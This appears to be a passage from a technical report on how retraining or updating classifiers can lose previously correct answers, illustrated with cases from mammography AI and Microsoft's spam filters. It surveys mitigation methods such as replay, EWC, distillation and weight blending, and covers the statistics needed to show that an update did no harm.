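The paper's summary compares the first version with the last, and on that comparison everything improved. The steps in between were less smooth. From 0.16 to 0.17, the program found four more of the 50 abnormal examinations and wrongly flagged four more of the 50 normal ones, so accuracy stayed at exactly 85%. Version 0.18 then reversed both changes and went further on specificity. (Its percentages can't come from 50 abnormal and 50 normal cases, so the last test may have used a slightly different set.)

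With so few cases, a change of four could easily be noise. The testers also chose the decision threshold that gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity on the test cases themselves. This inflates every version's results, and the loss of specificity in 0.17 may have come from a different threshold rather than worse recognition. The higher AUC is some evidence for the threshold explanation. Two of the nine authors work for the developer.

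A version passed the test if its AUC was at least 0.81 and none of its results fell more than 10% below the developer's claims for that version. The developer claimed a specificity of 82% for version 0.17, so the measured 78% was a pass. The rules did not require comparing this with the 86% specificity of the version it was replacing.

Live monitoring didn't help much in judging that update. The program was processing examinations from 112 medical facilities, and each month an expert graded a sample of its answers. The grades dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute this to a change of expert in month 15, and they may well be right. But version 0.17 also arrived in month 15, with a new network design and new categories of finding, and the monthly grades can't show which change lowered them. Having both experts grade the same batch of answers from both versions would have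 separated the two effects.

### The same model with different images

A program's output can change just as abruptly when nobody has modified the program. Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial mammography program called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, done between 2016 and 2019. With the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

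The vendor calculated a new threshold from local examinations, which exposed a second problem. In the early months, Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women. The rate then jumped to between 24% and 39% on four mammography machines, at a different date for each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. A fifth machine was not upgraded during the study.

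The staggered upgrade dates provide unusually good evidence about cause, because a change in the women attending, or in how doctors diagnosed cancer, would have affected all the machines at about the same time. The program stayed the same throughout, so new weights can't be responsible. The upgrade had altered the images in a way that affected Mia's performance but apparently not that of human readers. The first human reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity barely changed.

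To a screening clinic, this would have looked just like a bad update, but reverting to an older version of Mia would not have helped.

Separate thresholds for images made before and after the upgrade lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but Mia also missed more cancers. On the examinations kept aside for testing, it flagged 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers, down from 298 at the vendor's threshold. The first human reader had caught fewer, 261, but had recalled only 5.4% of women. The recalibration also needed known cancers from after the upgrade, and there were so few that the vendor had to ask for 35 more.

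The machines in Aberdeen were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a model that Google's mammography program also had problems with. In examinations from five British screening services, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's program would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. They think the arrival of the newer machines helps explain why the program at first flagged too many women in its silent trial at two London services. The human readers had also become more selective.

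The London team adjusted the thresholds to keep the recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's, but only one of the two services met that target.

At that stage, the team could check only recall rates. A program's recall rate is known the same day, but it may take years to learn whether it missed a cancer, and screening found only 73 cancers at the two services during the whole trial. If the new thresholds had caused the program to miss a few more cancers, the team would not have found out in two months of monitoring. Kelly and colleagues expect that moving the threshold can compensate for moderate shifts of this kind, but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining. If a vendor retrains for this reason, the images and the weights change at the same time, which makes any new errors harder to trace.

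### Microsoft's email filters

Email filters often have to distinguish between similar messages, because people who send spam try to make it resemble ordinary email. On 25 April 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, began treating legitimate messages from Gmail accounts as spam. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft said that a machine-learning model was misclassifying the messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks".

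On 1 May Microsoft announced that it had restored the previous version of the model and that monitoring had confirmed the fix. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) gives the same account. The errors do not seem to have been borderline. *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (janakkhadka, 2025), a post on Microsoft's user forum, describes Gmail messages that the filter had quarantined as high-confidence phishing, which is fraud using messages that appear to come from a trustworthy sender.

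By Microsoft's description, this was over-generalisation. The errors stopped when the company went back to the old model, and the Gmail messages presumably stayed much the same, so it is reasonable to conclude that something about the newer version was at fault. Retraining was not necessarily the cause. The two versions might have differed in their training data, their design or the thresholds that came with them, and Microsoft's statements do not go into this. The company also did not disclose how many customers the fault affected, so nobody outside it can calculate an error rate. The start time is uncertain too, because the notice reproduced in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025) puts it about 15 hours later than the press reports do.

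Three other incidents produced similar symptoms, and Microsoft's explanations point to different causes.

| Incident | Microsoft's explanation | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023: outgoing messages flagged as spam | A change to a rule | No learned model need have changed |
| December 2024: outgoing messages flagged as spam | A "recent change to our model" | A changed model, in some unspecified way |
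| April 2025: messages with Adobe links flagged as spam | The model confused them with spam | The model was wrong, but may not have changed |

The December 2024 notice, relayed in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024), is the most direct statement that a model change caused the errors. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* covers the faulty-rule incident. Administrators noticed that incident because copies of the flagged messages flooded their inboxes, and a faulty model would have looked much the same to them.

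The false alarms in the Adobe incident led careful users to expose their own employers' documents, a harm that a false-alarm rate doesn't measure. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft's security software was also marking genuine links to Adobe documents as malicious. Users sent the suspicious links to ANY.RUN, which analyses possible malware. ANY.RUN reported that users had uploaded more than a thousand files containing sensitive information from hundreds of companies, and it made the analyses private to stop the leak.

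### Why so few cases are public

A comparison like the Norwegian one requires both versions of the program, the original images, and several years of follow-up for every patient, and few organisations have all three. Larsen and colleagues could draw on a national cancer registry, but a hospital that has installed an update may no longer be able to run the old version.

There are far more systems in use than published comparisons. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* mentions a 2024 survey in which 48% of European radiology departments were already using AI in patient care. It also lists obstacles to auditing these systems, including a shortage of statistical expertise outside academic centres and too few databases that link a program's answers to patient outcomes. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own programs into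 radiology practice since 2019. In *State of the AI*, Mayo staff Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) still found few reports of practical experience with monitoring such programs after release.

Publication is often optional too. *Post deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, encourages departments to register new AI devices and share their audit methods, but a department that has little time or an embarrassing result can easily do neither.

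The cases that become public include too many sudden false alarms and too few missed detections. Wrongly blocked email gets attention within hours because senders and recipients complain, and Microsoft has to tell its customers something. If a new version misses a cancer that the old version would have flagged, nobody complains, because nobody knows what the old version would have done.

Developers' choices further skew the public record, in more than one direction. Companies have more reason to help publish a series of versions that ends in an improvement than one that doesn't. But they also test updates before release and presumably discard some of the worst, so the record omits failures that testing caught as well as those nobody noticed. The public cases show that an update can add false alarms and lose old detections while the average score improves, but not how often this happens, because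 nobody publishes the total number of updates.

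## Which ways of retraining keep old correct answers, and at what cost?

In published experiments, the better retraining methods usually prevent between a third and three quarters of negative flips, which are cases the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. These methods may require more storage or training time, slow the classifier's answers, or worsen its results on the new cases that prompted the update.

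### Storing old examples

The simplest method is replay, in which developers keep some old training examples and mix them with the new ones. A stricter version, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), checks each training step against the stored examples. If the step would raise their average loss, A-GEM removes the part of the step that would raise it.

When the two-weight classifier from earlier was trained only on the look-alike, it began to reject the old target after one step. If we store the target and apply A-GEM's correction, the target's score stays at 0.80 while the look-alike's slowly falls, and after twelve steps the classifier accepts the target and rejects the look-alike. In this case, A-GEM's average loss covers only one stored example. With 200 stored examples, the loss on a few can rise as long as it falls on the rest.

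In the malware study, Ghiani and colleagues stored 200 apps. Replay lowered the share of malware newly missed after an average update from 3.17% to 2.76%, compared with 1.16% for retraining on all the old data. A-GEM didn't help. A random store of 200 apps has about an 82% chance of containing no example of a malware family that makes up one app in a thousand. Larger stores, of up to 1,000 apps, cut the losses by nearly half in a variant that combined replay with focal distillation (described below).

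### Holding important weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples during the update itself. Before it, developers estimate how much each weight matters to the old answers, and then they train with the loss

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. It is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to that weight, averaged over the old examples. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for important weights, and λ sets the overall strength.

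EWC has a weakness in that it treats each weight separately. In the two-weight classifier, the old target's score is w₁ − w₂, so lowering both weights by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A-GEM corrected the look-alike this way. But EWC assigns both weights the same importance for the target (F is about 0.10 for each), so it penalises this harmless change as much as a harmful one of the same size.

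EWC has had mixed results. It did not reduce newly missed malware, which was 3.38% with EWC and 3.17% without it. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) had better results in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, where they trained a language model to classify requests to a voice assistant. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 1,500 requests and fine-tuned the old model, EWC lowered the negative flip rate (NFR) from 2.8% to 1.6% without reducing accuracy.

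Two differences between the studies may explain this. Schumann and colleagues also trained on the old requests, and they tuned λ on separate data, while Ghiani and colleagues used a single small value. Tuning is slow, because every value of λ requires another training run, and each run took 1.9 times as long as normal.

### Imitating the old model's outputs

Distillation constrains a network's outputs instead of its weights, so it also works when the new network has a different design. Both versions process each training example, and the new one incurs a penalty for giving different scores. Yan and colleagues developed a variant called focal distillation, which increases the penalty where the old model was right:

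loss = L_labels + λ Σᵢ (α + β rᵢ) · ½‖z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)‖².

z is the list of raw scores for all classes, and rᵢ is 1 if the old model classified example i correctly and 0 if it didn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty has a weight of 6 on examples the old model got right and 1 on the others. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary distillation.

The researchers tested several settings on the simplest update, a ResNet-18 trained a second time on the same ImageNet photographs. The old network's error was 30.24%.

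| α | β | New error | NFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (no distillation) | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

The best setting prevented about 2,000 of the 50,000 test photographs from flipping, but raised the error rate by 0.18 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation. Imitating the old network only where it was right (α = 0) prevented far fewer flips. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to reproduce its correct answers.

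The failure at β = 20 is harder to explain. An exact copy of the old network would have no negative flips, so too much imitation can't fully explain the failure. The heavily weighted penalty may have made the training steps too large, but Yan and colleagues didn't investigate.

Imitation also prevents some corrections. In this experiment, the positive flip rate dropped from 6.39% to 2.12%, about as steeply as the NFR. That did no harm, because the second network was no better than the first. In a real upgrade, imitation does more harm the better the new network would have been on its own. When Yan and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a larger ResNet-50, focal distillation lowered the NFR from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised the error from 25.85% to 26.32%. When they also doubled the number of training images, it lowered the NFR from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error from 23.8% to 28.6%. In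 that second update, focal distillation prevented more than four corrections for each old correct answer it kept.

Amazon's Alexa team tested focal distillation on language requests in *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding* (Caciolai, Weber and colleagues, 2023). When the task was to sort whole requests by topic or intention, it removed 28% to 34% of the flips on public data and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points. On the same tasks with data from the team's deployed dialogue system, it removed 55% and 36% of the flips for English requests but only 9% and 3% for German ones. The old and new German models had the same training data and differed only by chance, a situation in which Yan and colleagues had removed nearly two thirds of the flips. When the task was to label the individual words of a request, focal distillation removed only 3% to 16% of the flips, so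 a published reduction may not hold for a developer's own task or data.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble runs several independently trained networks on each input and averages their scores. Yan and colleagues compared two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks each. The NFR between them was 1.70%, and the error fell to 26%, so ensembling both kept old correct answers and improved accuracy. But each ensemble has 187 million weights instead of a single network's 12 million, and every input has to go through all 16 networks.

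Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explain why averaging reduces flips. For a given image, training the same design many times produces scores that scatter around a mean μ with covariance Σ. The average of m networks has the same mean, but its covariance is only Σ/m. The difference between an old and a new ensemble therefore has

mean μ_old − μ_new and covariance (Σ_old + Σ_new)/m.

Suppose the right class for an image leads by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between training runs. A single network gets the image wrong in 16% of runs, and the chance that one run gets it right and the next gets it wrong is 13%. Averaging 16 networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, so an ensemble gets the image wrong about one time in 30,000.

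Ensembling can make wrong answers more stable. If the right class trails by 0.5 on average, a single network still gets the image right in 31% of runs, but an ensemble does so in only 2%. Averaging also can't remove the part of the change due to new data or a new design, which is the difference between μ_old and μ_new. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, ensembles of four networks lowered the NFR only from 8.05% to 6.72%.

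ELODI is designed to get the same benefit from one network. Developers train eight copies of the new design, average their scores, and train a single network to match the average on the ten highest-scoring classes. They discard the eight copies before release. In an upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this reduced the NFR from 4.30% to 2.11%, close to the 1.95% of ensembles, and lowered the new network's error from 24.7% to 23.1%. Each release requires training nine networks, but running the released one takes no more computation than usual.

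ELODI works best if developers also used it to train the old version, which most haven't done. The old ResNet-18 in that experiment was an ELODI network too. If the old network was trained differently, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for departing from its scores. Other researchers tested ELODI with such a penalty, using an ordinary old network and doubling the number of classes, and it reduced the NFR only from 9.15% to 7.61%.

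### Mixing old and new weights

Schumann and colleagues' own method takes place after training. They fine-tune the old model as usual and then blend the two sets of weights:

θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new.

α is the old weights' share of the blend. Blending requires no further training, so developers can try many values of α and keep one that preserves the new model's accuracy on separate data. The released model runs at normal speed.

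For a linear classifier, blending two sets of weights blends their scores in the same way. In the two-weight example, the old weights (1, 0.2) give the target a score of 0.8 and the look-alike 0.9, while the weights (−3, −4) give them 1 and −1. Halfway between, the scores are 0.9 and −0.05, so the classifier keeps the target and narrowly rejects the look-alike. Blending works like this in deep networks only if the two sets of weights are close together. When Schumann and colleagues retrained from the original pre-trained model instead of the old classifier, the new weights were three times as far from the old ones, and most blends of the two performed badly.

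They compared the main methods on the voice-assistant requests.

| Training method | Accuracy | NFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from the original pre-trained model | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning the old classifier | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| The same with EWC | 83.3% | 1.6% |
| The same with distillation | 83.5% | 1.5% |
| Blending old and new weights | 83.4% | 1.4% |
| Blending old weights with the average of 16 new models | 83.5% | 0.7% |

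EWC, distillation and blending perform too similarly to rank, so blending's main advantage is that it takes little computation. On banking queries, it halved the fine-tuned classifier's NFR from 1.6% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.5%. It did not help when a news article classifier gained a fourth class, where the NFR was 3.6% with blending and 3.5% with plain retraining. The old weights contain no information about the new class, so accuracy on that class drops quickly to zero as their share of the blend grows.

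### Protecting old classes from new ones

Margin-preserving training, introduced in November 2025 in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, aims to keep old answers correct when new classes are added. During training, the loss adds a constant k to the score of every new class. If k = 1.5, the photograph that scores 3.0 for "cat" and 2.7 for the new class "dog" has a dog score that counts as 4.2 in the loss, so training pushes the two scores apart until "cat" has a much larger lead. The developers remove k before release, and the old classes keep the extra margin.

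Because this puts the new classes at a disadvantage, the method adds focal distillation from two networks, the old one and an ordinary new one trained on all the classes. When the number of ImageNet classes grew from 500 to 1,000, the full method reduced the NFR from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the constant alone reduced it to 7.71%.

The method, which needs an extra network and a tuned value of k, cut error on the old classes from 28.4% to 24.7%, but total error hardly changed (32.9% before, 32.8% after). Since the test has as many photographs of new classes as of old ones, error on the new classes must have risen from about 37% to 41%. That would make the method a poor choice for a hospital that retrains a classifier to recognise an additional disease.

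### When fewer flips hide other losses

Ghiani and colleagues added focal distillation to their malware detectors and report that it halved the losses, though the effect differed between their two collections of apps.

| Collection and training method | Malware newly missed | Harmless apps newly flagged | Malware detected overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: plain fine-tuning | 3.17% | 0.48% | 84.0% |
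| First: with focal distillation | 1.05% | 0.13% | 83.7% |
| Second: plain fine-tuning | 2.92% | 0.27% | 84.9% |
| Second: with focal distillation | 1.75% | 0.08% | 81.3% |
| Second: retraining on all old data | 0.54% | 0.07% | 92.3% |

On the first collection, focal distillation prevented two thirds of the losses with almost no downside. On the second, detectors trained with it lost fewer old detections but found less malware in total. Detection varied a lot between updates, but chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because detection fell with every method to which Ghiani and colleagues added focal distillation on that collection. Full retraining was better on every measure, but it requires a team to store and process all the data.

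Retraining can preserve more correct answers on normal images yet leave a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues took networks that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks and updated them with ordinary focal distillation. In one update, this lowered the NFR on normal images from 3.27% to 1.12%. But under attack the network's error rose from 41% to 84%, and attacks that had failed against the old version now succeeded on 40% of the images. The cause was probably the fine-tuning on unaltered images, which did nothing to preserve the network's resistance.

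Their remedy searches for the worst alteration x′ of each training image, within a small limit, and minimises

γ L(y, z_new(x′)) + α D(z_new(x′), z_source(x′)) + β r(x′) D(z_new(x′), z_old(x′)).

D is the squared distance defined earlier, r(x′) is 1 if the old model classifies the altered image correctly, and "source" is the stronger network before fine-tuning. In the same update, the NFR was 2.27% and the error under attack stayed at 40%. The gain over installing the stronger network alone was modest. Across ten updates, the NFR fell by an average of 1.0 points and the rate of newly successful attacks by 0.2. Training was also slower because it involved attacking every image.

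### Keeping both versions

Developers can also keep the old model and decide case by case which version to trust. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, trained a small extra network, called a gate, that gives each input a number g between 0 and 1. The final scores are

(1 − g) · z_old/T + g · z_new,

where T is a constant that scales the old model's scores. They train the new model alone first, because otherwise the gate quickly learns to rely on the old one.

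Across three language tasks and two kinds of upgrade, this method removed 62% of the negative flips on average without lowering accuracy. In one upgrade of a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, it lowered the NFR from 2.18% to 0.78%. A simple equal average of the old and new models' scores lowered it to 1.06%, so most of the benefit came from including the old model's scores. Running both models takes more computing power, and a third version would presumably require running all three or dropping the oldest. Lai and colleagues suggest storing the old model's scores for inputs it has already seen and, for each new input, using the scores of the nearest stored one.

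A photo library can compare versions using the labels it has already stored. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, use Bayes' rule to decide when to replace a stored label. Suppose an old model with 80% accuracy labelled a picture "truck" and a new one with 90% accuracy says "deer". If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other classes, the odds in favour of "deer" are

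(0.9/0.1) / (0.8/0.2) = 2.25.

An owner who considers a lost correct label ten times as bad as a missed correction would keep "truck". The new model would have to be nearly 98% accurate for its label to replace the old one, so this rule blocks many corrections too. If both models tend to fail on the same pictures, the true odds in favour of the new model are higher than the calculated odds, and the rule blocks more corrections than it should. For example, the odds rise to 3 if both are wrong on 5% of pictures instead of the 2% that independence implies. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

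A cruder rule for rare and dangerous targets is to report a target whenever either the old or the new version does, which keeps every old detection. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, this rule would have kept the 11 cancers that lost their top score and flagged 700 of the 737 cancers found at screening. But it also keeps every false alarm from both versions.

### Resetting the threshold

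Retraining often moves all the scores up or down, so developers should choose the decision threshold again. They run the new model on labelled cases that were not used in training, then use the scores to pick a threshold that meets the requirement, such as 95% sensitivity.

Whether this brings back a lost detection depends on how the scores changed. The following example has three tumours and three healthy cases.

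| Version | Tumour scores | Healthy scores | Threshold that finds every tumour | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| New, all scores 0.3 lower | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New, one tumour much lower | 0.9, 0.8, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.33 | 2 |

In the last row, one tumour now scores lower than two healthy cases. Any threshold low enough to flag the tumour also flags both healthy cases, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Changing the order requires further training or another model.

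The choice of threshold can still greatly affect how many correct answers are kept. Zhang also tried adding a separate scoring program to decline unanswerable questions, without retraining the vision-language model. At the program's default threshold, the system declined 298 ordinary questions that it had previously answered correctly. Zhang then used held-out questions to choose a threshold that would lose at most 0.5% of ordinary questions this way, and the system lost only 8 on the test questions. With a limit of zero, it lost none. But the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 92% at the default threshold to 74% with the 0.5% limit and 62% with the limit of zero.

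### Missing cases and old mistakes

All of these methods except keeping the old model depend heavily on the data available during the update. Replay protects the stored examples, EWC measures importance on the old examples that developers still have, and distillation compares the two versions only on the images it receives. If none of those images shows a pedestrian in a wheelchair, the loss does not directly penalise the new network for no longer recognising one. The network may still recognise wheelchair users if they look enough like the pedestrians in the data. Angioni and colleagues prove that training with a limit on lost answers works as intended when there is enough data, but their proof assumes that the training and test cases come from the same source.

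Imitation also preserves mistakes. In the two-weight classifier, the old version gives the look-alike a score of 0.9 and wrongly accepts it. With λ = 1 and α = 1, the new label pushes the score down while distillation pulls it back towards 0.9, and the score settles at about 0.32. The classifier will therefore keep accepting the look-alike however long it is trained. To correct this, the developers would have to reduce α below about 0.56 or leave the look-alike out of the distillation penalty. Leaving it out is safer when an update is meant to correct particular errors.

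Wrong labels and shortcuts are harder to handle, because the old model appears to be right. If the old model found tumours by a hospital's marking on the film, focal distillation with β = 5 puts six times the weight on reproducing those answers. Schumann and colleagues warn that their blending method "solidifies" harmful predictions and biases in the same way.

Caciolai and colleagues tested focal distillation with deliberately mislabelled requests. It still reduced flips when the classifier sorted public requests into broad topics, and sometimes raised accuracy. But when the classifier had to identify the user's exact intention, accuracy fell by 3% to 6% relative to plain retraining, and flips increased by up to 32%. Giving less weight to examples that looked mislabelled didn't reliably help.

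None of these studies tested its method on a separate set of look-alikes that the old classifier had correctly rejected. The closest results are for similar classes. Yan and colleagues reduced the NFR from 7.77% to 2.71% on photographs of more than 5,000 wild species, many of which resemble each other, but every photograph showed a species the network was trained to recognise. The harmless apps in the malware study were true non-targets, but few would have resembled malware. A developer who wants an update to keep rejecting particular look-alikes should put some of them in the replay store and test both the old and new versions on others.

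## How many test cases does it take to show that one update did no harm?

A few hundred test cases can expose a disastrous update, but ruling out a small loss takes far more. The number depends mainly on how rare errors have to be and how many answers the update changed. For example, to show that a gun detector accepts fewer than one look-alike in 10,000, developers need to test it on about 30,000 look-alikes, and it must reject them all.

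### When a test finds no errors

Suppose the detector rejects all n of the umbrellas, phones and crisp packets in a test. Its true false-alarm rate p on such objects may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely:

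(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. After 300 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 1%.

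If the test does find errors, the bound rises.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Developers have to choose a row before they start testing, because a team that plans for 30,000 cases, finds one error and then adds 17,000 more cases has given the detector two chances to pass.

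A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires no errors on 30,000 look-alikes. Measuring the rate takes far more cases than showing that it is below a limit. According to *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025), the number of cases needed to get within 10% of the true rate is about 370 divided by that rate, or 3.7 million for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

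All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and 30,000 video frames of the same ten umbrellas are far from independent. Face recognition has a subtler version of the problem. IJB-C, a widely used test collection, has pictures of 3,531 people, and its official protocol includes 15.6 million comparisons between different people. Many of those comparisons share a person, and one easily confused face can cause several false matches. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, estimated that at a false match rate of one in a million, the comparisons are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. That many would produce about three false matches on average, fewer than the minimum of 10 or 30 in common rules of thumb.

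The same issue affects certification. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which covers fingerprint and face readers used for logging in, records a minimum of 245 test subjects. That many subjects can form 29,890 pairs, close to the 30,000 that the rule of three requires for an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but the pairs are not independent because each subject appears in 244 of them.

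Test cases also have to be new to the classifier. Dai and colleagues tested a model on another collection of faces. Their audit flagged 89% of the people in it as also being in the training data. Removing those people from the test made the rate of missed matches 13.9 times higher at the same false match rate of one in a million.

### Two versions, the same cases

In the earlier example of two versions tested on the same 10,000 cases, accuracy rose from 90% to 92%, with 500 positive flips and 300 negative flips. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. We would then expect 400 of the 800 flips to be positive, with a standard deviation of about 14. The observed 500 is about seven standard deviations above that.

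McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains for classifiers, squares that distance:

(500 − 300)² / (500 + 300) = 50.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The chi-squared approximation needs at least 25 flips, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). With fewer, testers should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

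With b positive flips and c negative flips in n cases, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here the gain is 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 0.55 points. If the developers had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 cases, the margin of error would have been 0.79 points, and they would have needed about twice as many cases per version to reduce it to 0.55.

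The evidence that the update is better on average is overwhelming, but it still lost 300 correct answers. McNemar's test can't rule out such losses, because it only compares their number with the number of gains. An update with 3,000 flips in each direction would score zero. If the lost answers matter in themselves, the negative flip rate needs its own limit. In this example the rate is 3.0%, give or take 0.33 points, so the update would clearly fail a limit of 2%.

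The Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions shows how much the test's results can vary within one update. A top score counts as reporting a cancer.

| Cases | Gained | Lost | McNemar's statistic | Change in sensitivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 58 | 11 | 32 | +6.4 ± 2.2 |
| 200 interval cancers | 23 | 24 | 0.02 | −0.5 ± 6.7 |

The second row doesn't show that the update did no harm to interval cancers, because the data fit a loss of seven points nearly as well as a gain of six. A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few cases to detect one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) works through a case in which one model is two points better and 10% of the answers flip. McNemar's test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 test cases, and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.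 The same rates apply if the new model is two points worse, so a developer with 500 cases would usually miss the decline.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and the margin

The remedy is to use a non-inferiority test. Developers first agree on the largest loss they would tolerate, the margin M, and the update passes if the whole 95% interval for the gain lies above −M. A superiority test is stricter and requires the whole interval to lie above zero. A small test now counts against the update, because its wide interval is more likely to extend below −M. With a margin of two points, the interval-cancer result fails, since its interval reaches down to −7.2.

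If the two versions are in fact equally good, an update has an 80% chance of passing when the number of cases is about

n = 7.85 ρ / M²,

where ρ is the share of cases that flip in either direction.

| Share of cases that flip | M = 2 points | M = 1 point | M = 0.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 400 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 6% | 1,200 | 4,700 | 18,800 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,900 | 31,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The number also falls in proportion to the share of answers that flip, so updates made with methods such as distillation, which change fewer answers, need fewer test cases. In a test of sensitivity, every case has to be a real target. At the rate Norwegian screening finds cancers, collecting 4,700 would take about 750,000 examinations, so developers use archives that contain extra cancers.

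The margin should be based on the harm it would allow, worked out in the same way as the original requirement. If a screening programme finds 1,000 cancers a year, a margin of one point on sensitivity accepts up to ten more missed cancers a year. Whoever is responsible for the patients can decide whether faster reading or fewer false alarms would justify those extra misses. They have to decide before seeing the results, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick whatever margin the update meets.

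Testing a classifier also requires more than one margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures are sensitivity and specificity, wide margins can allow an update that does no more than lower the old model's threshold. For example, lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity by one point and reduce specificity by two. A specificity margin of three points would accept that as an improvement, even though the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing margins that favour updates with a better trade-off than any threshold on the old model could give. Even a sensible margin limits the loss from only one update, so small permitted losses can add up over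 several.

### Small groups and many groups

An update can pass the test overall and still perform worse on older women, or on images from one make of machine. Suppose a test contains 200 cases from such a group, and the update corrects six errors and introduces six new ones, or 3% each way. The measured change is zero, but the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.06/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 2,300 cases from that group.

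With so few flips, even a lopsided result proves little. If nine cases flip from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the group has lost three points of accuracy, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time. The rule of three doesn't help much either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, so n has to be the size of the subgroup. If the classifier misses none of 200 tumours in older women, its miss rate for that group could still be 1.5%.

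Checking many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this makes real harm harder to detect. Suppose a team tests 20 separate groups for significant harm, each at the 5% level. A harmless update then has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The standard correction divides the 5% by 20, which widens each group's margin of error from 3.4 to 5.2 points.

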